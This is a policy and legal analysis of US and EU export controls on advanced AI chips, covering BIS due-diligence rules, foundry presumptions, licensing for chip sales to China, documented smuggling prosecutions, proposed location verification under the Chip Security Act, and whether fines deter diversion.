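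Even after a sale, a company that learns someone has broken the export rules with a product may not sell, move, finance or service that product. For example, a server maker that learns smugglers have taken its machines to China may not repair them there without permission.

The European Union's nearest equivalent is the catch-all clause in Article 4 of its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods that are not on the EU's control list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that the goods are or may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or, in a country under an arms embargo, for military use. An exporter that is aware of such a purpose must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

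The EU regulation does not define awareness. Under 2024 European Commission guidelines on a similar clause for surveillance technology, awareness means positive knowledge, though exporters should take steps to inform themselves. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspicion. The EU-wide duty is therefore probably somewhat weaker than the American one, because a US exporter that is aware of a high probability of misuse must itself stop and apply for a licence.

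### Liability without knowledge

A company can also break the US rules unknowingly, because some licence requirements depend only on the item and its destination. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for unknowing violations. Criminal punishment requires a wilful violation.

Three hypothetical sales by a Californian company show when a seller can be liable for controlled chips that reach China. In the first, a clerk misreads a data sheet and ships a controlled chip to Shenzhen as if it were uncontrolled. The company can face a civil penalty even if it has a good compliance department. In the second, the company sells chips to a Japanese buyer that passes every check and later smuggles them to China. The buyer has broken the law, but the seller generally has not. In the third, another Japanese buyer gives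 a freight depot as the installation address, and the company sells to it without asking why. If those chips turn up in China, BIS can argue that the company knew they would be diverted.

The seller must achieve the required result for its own shipments, but only has to make an effort over what happens to the chips afterwards. A guarantee would also have made the seller responsible if the buyer resold them.

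The line between the two can shift, because BIS can change its reading of who a shipment is for. The headquarters test covers chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that, according to BIS, this wording has always covered chips that a Chinese company buys indirectly, even if someone else receives them, and chips in a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user. BIS advises companies in violation to report themselves. The knowledge test concerns facts, so it offers little protection to a company that knew who was paying but thought in good faith that only the recipient mattered.

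### Red flags, certificates and site visits

BIS published its guidance on 13 May 2025 in response to diversion schemes it had found. It lists eleven new red flags, in addition to older general ones. The main warning signs are these:

- The customer bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or has bought far more since then.
- The only address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use.
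- The company has little or no presence online.
- The customer will not say where its ultimate parent is, or the seller cannot learn where the chips will be installed.
- The recipient is a business with no obvious need for large numbers of chips, such as a freight forwarder or a mail centre.
- The customer shares an address with a party on a US government blacklist.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
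- The customer rents out computing power and cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China.

Some of the flags are much stronger evidence than others. A buyer that suddenly started ordering chips after October 2022, when the controls began, may be a front company. But ChatGPT came out the following month and honest demand rose too, so this first flag also applies to a large share of the cloud companies and laboratories that have entered the market since, nearly all of them presumably legitimate. A data centre without enough electricity for its order is much stronger evidence, because an honest buyer has no reason to pay for servers it can't run.

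If a sale raises a red flag, the seller must investigate and find a satisfactory explanation before going ahead. If it cannot, it should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

BIS also says that before doing business with a new customer, a seller should check when the company was founded, who owns it and whether its line of business fits the order. The seller should also seek an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the chips and for what. In it, the customer promises not to pass the chips on for military-intelligence use or for weapons of mass destruction. A customer that plans to resell the chips should give the next buyer's name and address. A customer that rents out computing power should attest that it does not let anyone use these chips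 to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country.

The data centre provides a separate written attestation that the user has permission to operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS calls it best practice to visit the site or have independent auditors confirm the attestation. It wants more scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site could power nearly 8,000 such chips, before counting the electricity for cooling. A room with a few dozen servers would fall far below that threshold, but smugglers could still use it as a staging post.

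Finally, the customer should promise to follow the export rules and to require the same promise from its own customers, including the requirement to pass it on. Lawyers call this a flow-down clause. It gives each company a duty to its supplier, even though the chip designer does not know most of these companies.

BIS presents most of this as advice and says companies need not replace checks that already work for them. But the advice has some legal force through the knowledge test. After May 2025, a seller of AI chips can hardly argue that it saw nothing odd in a buyer registered at a virtual office, because BIS had named that as a warning sign.

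### Controlled unless shown otherwise

A foundry that makes a chip for another company knows its customer, but it may not know how powerful the finished product will be. In October 2024, according to press reports, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List, and found a chip made by TSMC, which could not lawfully make such chips for Huawei without a licence. The chip reportedly came from orders placed by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

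Under the rules of the time, a foundry was supposed to treat a design as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS found several weaknesses in this test. A designer could misstate what its chip could do, and some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product. The foundry often couldn't check, because contracts could forbid it from analysing the customer's design files, and the files are a poor guide to performance.

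In January 2025 BIS therefore introduced a presumption. When a foundry or a packaging company exports a logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometre" process or a finer one, the rule treats it as a controlled data-centre chip until the company shows otherwise. The company can do so in three ways:

- The designer is on a list of approved designers, which began with 33 companies including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, or meets the conditions for "authorized" status, and attests to what the chip is.
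- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of the approved packaging companies, 24 at first, confirms the same.

If none of these works, the company needs a licence. Authorized designers must come from Taiwan or certain allied countries and hand over information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extends the deadline for applying to join the approved list to 31 December 2026, after which an applicant can keep authorized status for 180 days. BIS put Sophgo and 15 other companies on the Entity List when it announced the foundry rule.

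The presumption moves the burden of proof from BIS to the foundry. Suppose an unknown designer orders a chip with 45 billion transistors and says it is for processing video. The old rules did not treat the transistor count as a warning sign, so the foundry could probably have accepted the designer's word unless something else looked wrong. To punish the foundry, BIS would have had to prove that the chip was controlled. Under the new rule, the foundry must assume the chip is controlled, and BIS doesn't have to find out anything about it first. The foundry can't attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, so it needs an approved or authorized designer, or a licence.

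This is still milder than a guarantee, since the foundry has a defined way out and can rely on what it or its packaging partner can observe. But it applies to a huge number of harmless products, because phones and cars also use chips from these processes. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chip makers' trade body, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for AI training. It also sought exemptions for small batches of prototypes and for a foundry's own test chips, and asked whether "dummy" transistors, which only help keep the chip's surface even, count towards the limit.

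BIS's November 2026 rule made the presumption stricter by removing the second and third ways to rebut it if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in one of the five countries newly subject to a licence requirement. For these customers, the designer's identity and status now matter more than the transistor count. Holland & Knight notes that designers from some friendly countries, notably Israel, cannot qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

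### Selling an H200 to China

Until January 2026, BIS refused almost all applications to send advanced AI chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000, has a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well above them. The United States raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

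Several of the conditions protect American buyers' supply and have little to do with misuse. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity needed to fill them. For each product, the total computing power sent to China may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received. If US customers have received 400,000 H200s, for example, no more than 200,000 may go to China.

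The remaining conditions concern the buyer and the use. The exporter must:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or certain weapons uses, and that no forbidden party will get remote access to them
- give BIS the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers, and describe the site's physical security
- list any intended remote users who are in, or have their ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela
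- verify that a buyer who rents out the chips will not transfer model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission
- have an independent laboratory in the United States test a sample from every shipment

The laboratory test is a duty of result that an exporter can easily meet, because it concerns the exporter's own product. It shows that a chip is no more powerful than stated in the application, but not how it will be used. The confirmation about remote access is much closer to a guarantee of use, because it concerns what a Chinese company will do with the chips after they arrive, which Nvidia can't ensure by itself. The rule lets exporters get much of the information from the buyer, which suggests that BIS is really asking them to enquire seriously and report the answers honestly. BIS also says it will routinely check whether relevant parts of the certifications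 are accurate.

In January BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Oddly, an H200 for a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai therefore had a better chance of a licence than the same chip for its subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. The difference may have narrowed in November. A&O Shearman describes the case-by-case policy as covering some chips for Chinese-headquartered companies as well as those going to China.

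### Foreign subsidiaries, five countries and the UAE

For about a year, some exporters were unsure whether those subsidiaries needed a licence. The requirement dates from November 2023. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) says this announcement created an opening. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes confusion in the industry.

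BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, made clear that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company outside the United States that has a Chinese parent. BIS maintained that this had always been the rule. It allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using the chips they already had until further notice, but Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it did not define the phrase. A buyer's address in Singapore, for example, is therefore weak evidence that a sale needs no licence. The seller has to trace the buyer's ownership up to the ultimate parent, and the chain may run through several holding companies in places where ownership is secret.

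In November BIS took over part of that job. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In reviewing applications, BIS considers how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates in enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. The same rule adds a worldwide control on chips for data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

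Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this licence if the exporter files monthly reports, which give BIS a record of where the chips went. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American company can therefore keep installing chips in data centres in Malaysia, while a Malaysian company with the same plans has to apply for a licence. The location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to whether it can be trusted, but American investigators and courts can at least reach a US parent easily.

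In July 2026, BIS introduced a separate arrangement for the United Arab Emirates. Chips for the UAE need a licence unless the recipient and every user are on a list of approved entities. The list includes UAE government agencies, subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies and two Emirati AI companies. Approval for the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies", a phrase the rule does not define, as Morgan Lewis notes. When a buyer is on the list, the seller does not have to work out whether it is the kind of company that should have these chips, which is the hardest question about a buyer. But the listing does not protect a seller that knows of a forbidden use.

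### Seeing beyond the first buyer

The industry regularly objects that a seller cannot know who gets its chips after its direct customers. Huang made this argument to the Senate when he blamed customers several steps removed from Nvidia. The Semiconductor Industry Association makes a more technical version of it. If a chip's designer has no special status, the foundry must get the packaging company's attestation about the finished chip before shipping it the wafer. The finished chip does not exist yet, so the packaging company can only attest to the planned chip.

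BIS has accepted part of this argument. It based the foundry rule on measures that companies can check, because a foundry knows which process it used and can get the transistor count from the packager. It also put the reporting duty on the foundries, since only a few can make these chips and they deal with many more designers and packagers. BIS says sellers of finished chips should ask who the next customer is, make each buyer pass the rules on, and treat a refusal to answer as a possible warning sign. When Bosch, the German engineering company, agreed in June 2026 to pay a penalty over shipments to Huawei, BIS's head of enforcement complained that the company had not shown the "increased vigilance" that BIS expects. But the recipients were Huawei and its affiliates, so the case doesn't settle how vigilant a seller must be about a buyer three sales down the line.

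The objection is weakest for the second link in the chain, because Nvidia can ask a server maker where its machines are going and refuse to supply one that won't answer. The objection gets stronger with each further link, because the first seller has to rely on companies it has never met. If four buyers in a row each had a 95% chance of checking the next one properly, all four would do so only about 81% of the time. This calculation also assumes that the buyers are honest, but a smuggler will sign any certificate. A signed certificate still helps investigators by giving them a named person and a false statement to pursue.

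Even a perfect check can go out of date. A buyer that is honest when it signs may go bankrupt a year later, and its creditors may sell the servers to the highest bidder.

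## How is a chip seller's promise checked and punished after delivery?

After delivery, a seller of AI chips relies mainly on papers the buyer signed and on occasional visits to the buyer's site. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan say that smugglers forged the papers and staged the visits. Congress is considering a bill that would require exported chips to have electronic location verification. Regulators can already fine a seller twice the value of an unlawful sale, but that may not deter a seller who stands to profit greatly and is unlikely to be caught.

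### Forged papers and dummy servers

The table lists the main diversion cases up to early December 2026. Except where the accused pleaded guilty, the accounts of what they did are allegations.

| Case | Scale | Promise that failed | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro (US) | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted within a few weeks | The buyer's claim to be the end user; inspections | One guilty plea, one trial due in March 2027, one fugitive |
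| Hao Global (Texas) | At least $160 million of chips exported or meant for export | Statements about the end user; a promise not to export without a licence | The trader and his company pleaded guilty; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Earthmade (California) | More than $300 million of hardware | End-user papers | One man charged |
| Flying Tiger (Taiwan) | 130 servers ordered, 74 sent to China | A promise not to resell; a site inspection | Nine people charged |
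| Megaspeed (Singapore) | Disputed | Nvidia's access to inspect | Under investigation and on a US trade blacklist |

In the Supermicro case, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers as if for its own use, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. When Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly deceived them with thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that did not work. They allegedly reused some of the dummies for a U.S. Commerce Department inspection, after using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

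Dummy servers with genuine labels may fool inspectors who only count boxes and read serial numbers. Inspectors can catch them by picking a few machines at random, switching them on and running a calculation, which a dummy can't do. This test is easy in a data centre but awkward in a warehouse, which is one reason to be suspicious of a buyer whose servers are still in storage.

Ting-Wei Sun, a broker whom the authorities call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The four counts include conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and a former sales manager in Taiwan has not appeared in court.

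Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. An inquiry led by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, although the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, points out that a 2024 inquiry reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, apparently while the alleged scheme was running. File reviews are poorly suited to detecting schemes that depend on forged documents.

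The Texas case is firmer because the main defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, has admitted his part. He and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports of Nvidia chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China reports from the court papers that Hsu bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo. He told its compliance team that the first 60 circuit boards, which cost $10.8 million and hold up to eight chips each, were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. For the next order, he named an AI company in Thailand.

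Hao Global had been inactive for almost ten years before it began buying chips, and it operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. The court papers do not indicate that Lenovo took part, and Lenovo says that Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork. But one visit to the office would have raised doubts about a customer ordering hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. Hsu had also acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence. The acknowledgement did not stop him, but it made it hard to plead ignorance later.

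Federal agents stopped one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025. After that, workers in warehouses around New York allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and shippers declared the boards as "adapters". In May, following a tip, agents removed chips from a warehouse in New Jersey. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken the chips, and someone on their side paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips reached China before the operation ended. They accuse Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan of arranging the relabelling and helping to recover the seized chips. Both have pleaded not guilty.

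Prosecutors in California describe a similar method in their case against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer. His papers named users in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports then needed no licence, and freight forwarders allegedly sent the servers on to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the indictment cites an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers in one order, invoiced at about $7.6 million, had gone to China.

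In Taiwan, the inspection itself worked, since the inspectors saw a site that could not run 130 servers. According to Tom's Hardware, a sales manager at Nvidia Taiwan then allegedly told headquarters that the inspection was complete, and a Supermicro manager who learned where the servers were really going took a share of the commissions. Sixteen servers went straight to China, 50 went through Indonesia and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The scheme unravelled when the smugglers declared the remaining 56 for export to Japan and had to produce an export permit. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) counts one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees among the accused. (Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the total at eight people.)

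GZERO Media notes that Nvidia and Supermicro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. An independent inspector who reported directly to the compliance department would remove that conflict of interest and would cost little compared with the price of 130 servers.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Nvidia had a closer relationship with Megaspeed than with most final buyers. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's programme for cloud companies in 2023, which gave it priority access to new chips. According to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia will not sell to.

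Megaspeed allegedly acquired servers that ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. The US government recently added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to a trade blacklist. That is an administrative decision, and no court has ruled on the allegation. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and is still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

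Megaspeed's refusal to let Nvidia open all its boxes is hard to interpret. The Korea Times reports that Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre sets them up. This delay means an honest customer may have a large stock of unopened boxes, but it also gives a smuggler plenty of time to empty them. A refusal to open boxes is good grounds for stopping further sales, but it does not prove that earlier deliveries were diverted.

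Senators spent much of the hearing on what Huang had known and when. He now accepts that smuggling happens, but in November 2025 he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion". When Senator Elizabeth Warren read that statement back to him, he replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, and that he had "made statements that were truthful", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He told another senator that he first suspected diversion "around 2025". He could not recall when he learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, which senators found hard to believe.

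The dates matter legally because, under export law, a seller who is aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. After a closed-door interview before the hearing, Representative Brian Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Willful blindness about a particular sale could make that sale unlawful. But Mast's remark is an opinion, not a finding, and Huang testified that Nvidia had complied with all export rules.

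Testimony about who is responsible for export compliance at Nvidia may do more damage to the company's claim that it took care. Lawmakers said Huang had described the general counsel as responsible, but that the general counsel had told them he was not in charge of it. Huang has since promised a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on national security and export controls, and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

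### Measuring how far away a chip is

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in or near the place where it is supposed to be. The simplest method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A checking server at a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
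3. The server checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer recorded for that chip. A valid signature means that the answer came from a device holding the chip's secret key.
4. The server measures the time between question and answer, and converts it into a maximum distance.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. The maximum distance in kilometres is 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay.

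The method is hard to cheat because a smuggler can slow a reply down but cannot make it arrive faster than physics allows. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so over fibre a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer. Putting another computer in Singapore to pass messages along doesn't help, since that computer lacks the key and must still wait for the chip in Shenzhen. (Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious checker would treat a 10-millisecond reply as meaning within 1,500 km. Shenzhen would still be too far away.)

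A slow reply can mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. Repeating the test and using the fastest reply helps to reduce the effect of network delays. Distinguishing between nearby places is harder. Shanghai is only about 700 km from Taipei, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Taipei would not show which side of the Taiwan Strait a chip was on. The checker would need a much faster reply or several servers in different places that each rule out part of the map.

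Even a perfect measurement would show only where a chip is, not who owns it, who is using it or what it is computing. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass the test even if a Chinese laboratory were renting it over the internet. A chip also cannot respond while it is switched off or cut off from the network, as some secure data centres are for good reasons. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, another device could respond in its place.

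Location verification would have helped in some of the cases above, but mostly after the chips had left. The dummy servers could not have signed a response, so a remote test of each serial number would have exposed them without an inspector visiting the warehouse, but the real servers were already in China by then. Hsu's boards could not have responded from inside a shipping crate, so a missing response would be useful mainly after an installation deadline. If a buyer promised to install its servers within, say, 90 days and none had responded by then, the seller would know where to send an inspector.

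Nvidia has already built part of this system. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software that data-centre operators could choose to install, which would report the condition, use and location of their chips. Nvidia said the software could not switch a chip off. The software helps operators keep track of their own hardware, but a smuggler will not install it. It would become a real check if Nvidia made it a condition of sale and withheld updates and further deliveries from customers whose chips stopped reporting.

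### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks, now optional, a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties support it. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled AI chips, and products containing them, have a location-verification mechanism before export. Exporters would also have to tell the department promptly if they received credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had gone to an unauthorised user, or had been the target of tampering. The department would study whether to require further security features later.

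The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The Korea Times reports that lawmakers of both parties want to act on chip exports before the end of the year. If they don't, the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced. At the hearing, Warren accused Huang of successfully lobbying to keep new chip restrictions out of the previous year's defence bill (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

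The bill would require a chip seller to fit its chips with the location mechanism and to report diversion, but not to guarantee that the chips stay where they should. Fitting the mechanism is a duty of result, meaning that trying is not enough, but it concerns only the seller's own product. The duty to report depends on what the seller learns, but if a chip regularly reports its position, the seller would have difficulty not knowing about diversion.

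Supporters of technical checks argue that the present system relies too much on paperwork and a small number of inspectors. The dummy servers support their case, as does Huang's statement that Nvidia loses track of its chips after they pass through several customers. A technical check would examine the chip itself, however many companies had handled it.

Nvidia has objected mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 its security chief, David Reber, wrote that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". A kill switch is a hidden way to disable a chip remotely, and it would be dangerous if criminals learned to use it, because hospitals and banks also run on these chips. But the bill as introduced requires a way to verify location, not to disable anything. A function that signs a random number is much less useful to an attacker, though any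 new function needs careful testing, and 180 days is a short time to change hardware. Software for chips that already hold a secret key would be quicker.

Chipmakers also worry that foreign customers will avoid a product that reports to an American company or to the US government, and the Chinese government has given them some reason to. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell in China, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. No law required tracking at the time, so the proposal alone caused Nvidia trouble with Chinese customers.

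Beijing's complaint has some merit for chips sold lawfully to China, whose buyers would have to trust a foreign supplier with information about their data centres, but little for chips that US law bars from China altogether. Buyers in other countries also have a fair interest in privacy, which the law could protect by limiting the report to a distance and a serial number. The check requires no information about the chip's calculations.

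### Three fines

BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction or a fixed sum per violation, whichever is higher. Three recent settlements give an idea of how it uses this power, though none involved finished AI chips.

| Company | Unlawful exports | Penalty to BIS | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials (February 2026) | Chip-making machines worth about $126 million | About $252 million | Shipped through South Korea to a Chinese company on a US blacklist |
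| Bosch (June 2026) | Sensors and car software worth about $72.4 million | About $36.2 million | Sold to Huawei and its affiliates; Bosch reported itself |
| Cadence (July 2025) | Chip-design hardware, software and technology | $95 million | Chinese subsidiary's staff knowingly supplied developers of military supercomputers |

Applied Materials paid twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, while Bosch paid half the value. Bosch probably paid less in large part because it reported the violations and cooperated. The sensors also have ordinary uses in phones and cars. Bosch separately agreed with the Justice Department to give up profits, and will pay about $3.6 million of them. In return, BIS suspended the same amount of its own penalty.

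Cadence also agreed to plead guilty to criminal conspiracy and forfeit $45 million in a deal with the Justice Department. Its case is closer to the diversion cases because its employees knew who the real customers were. Applied Materials also had to accept conditions beyond its fine, including several audits of its export compliance and yearly certifications to BIS. The people responsible for the shipments no longer work at Applied Materials.

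All three companies paid penalties for their own sales to parties on a US blacklist, so the settlements are a poor guide to what BIS would demand from a chip designer that had been careless about a reseller.

### When does a fine deter?

Suppose a seller can make an unlawful sale of $100 million and earn $70 million on it, a realistic margin for a leading chip designer. The maximum civil penalty is $200 million. The expected fine is $200 million multiplied by the seller's estimate of the probability of discovery, so it exceeds the profit only if that estimate is above 35% (70 ÷ 200). A seller that cares only about money and puts the probability at 20% will go ahead, because the expected fine of $40 million is less than the $70 million profit.

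A seller that faces the maximum penalty breaks even when its chance of being caught is half its profit margin, so a 5% chance is enough to deter a distributor that earns 10%. Fines are therefore weakest against the companies and middlemen with the highest margins, and smuggling raises margins. Taiwanese prosecutors put the profit on the 74 diverted servers at about $21 million, and GZERO Media values the servers at roughly $40 million. If the smugglers paid close to that, they marked the servers up by about half.

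A reduced fine for companies that confess gives them a reason to report old violations they discover. At Bosch's rate, a company that reports an illegal $100 million sale would pay $50 million. If it keeps quiet, it risks a $200 million fine. Counting only the fine, confessing is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above 25%. But the discount is too lenient for deliberate sales, since a company that made a $70 million profit and then confessed would still be $20 million ahead. The discount makes sense only if the authorities also take the profit or refuse it to companies that broke the rules on purpose.

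Taking the profit from sellers who are caught raises their loss from $200 million to $270 million, which lowers the break-even chance of discovery from 35% to about 26%. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports under US rules and bars others from supplying it with controlled goods. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, halted its main operations within weeks of such an order in 2018. If discovery carries a 10% chance of losing export business worth $1 billion in future profits, the expected cost rises by $100 million and the break-even chance falls from 35% to about 23%, even if the seller keeps the profit.

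The threat is less credible against some companies than others. Nvidia's chips come from a foundry in Taiwan and go to customers all over the world, so a full denial order could close much of its business and leave American allies without chips. BIS would probably hesitate to issue one. The threat is also weak against a shell company such as Hao Global, which had been idle for years and had no export business to lose. Its owner could have abandoned it before paying any fine.

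Criminal law can punish people who are unaffected by a company's fine. If only the company is fined, a salesperson who took a commission on a diverted order keeps it, and the shareholders pay the penalty. Conspiring to violate US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, but sentences may be much shorter. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Some defendants also remain abroad, beyond the reach of US authorities.

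Raising the chance of discovery may be cheaper than raising the penalties. In the example, raising it from 20% to 40% turns an expected gain of $30 million into an expected loss of $10 million. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told The Wire China that BIS should be able to reward people who report violations, perhaps with a share of the penalty, as a bill in Congress would encourage. The Texas investigation advanced because agents received an unpaid tip. Many experienced staff have left BIS since the start of 2025, which probably lowers the chance of discovery.

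Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told the same publication that eliminating smuggling altogether would not be cost-effective. That seems right, and it is also an argument against a strict guarantee. The calculation above assumes that the seller chooses to break the law, but a seller deceived by a forger has made no such choice. A larger fine can only encourage that seller to check more carefully or sell to fewer people.

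### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

Critics of tighter controls argue that they push buyers to Huawei, which designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, so American companies lose sales without denying China much computing power. A US jury convicted Huawei of fraud and conspiring to steal trade secrets in November 2026, but the company has expanded into chipmaking despite years of restrictions, according to *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026). An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China early in 2026 that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare". Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it wants permission to sell more.

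Chinese buyers' behaviour suggests that Huawei's chips are only a partial substitute for Nvidia's. GZERO Media reports that Chinese universities and research institutes were still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips in November 2026. The Wire China cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed US official said that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, may have trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy. Smugglers would also struggle to charge high mark-ups if customers could legally buy an equally good chip from Huawei.

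The performance gap helps explain this. Huawei said that its Ascend 950PR, which it planned to release in early 2026, would perform 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a total processing performance of about 8,000, roughly half that of Nvidia's H200 and less than a quarter of the B200's. A buyer can make up some of the difference by using more chips, but this takes more electricity and networking. The weaker chip may be good enough for a laboratory that runs modest simulations, so controls on Nvidia's chips hold back such a laboratory less than they hold back a developer of leading models.

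The objection also applies more to some measures than to others. A Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy a B200 already has good reason to consider Huawei. Catching smugglers removes its illegal alternative and may well send some orders to Huawei, but American companies lose no lawful sales. By contrast, allowing the H200 into China under licence, as the United States has done since January 2026, should reduce both smuggling of that chip and demand for Huawei's, but should also give China more computing power.

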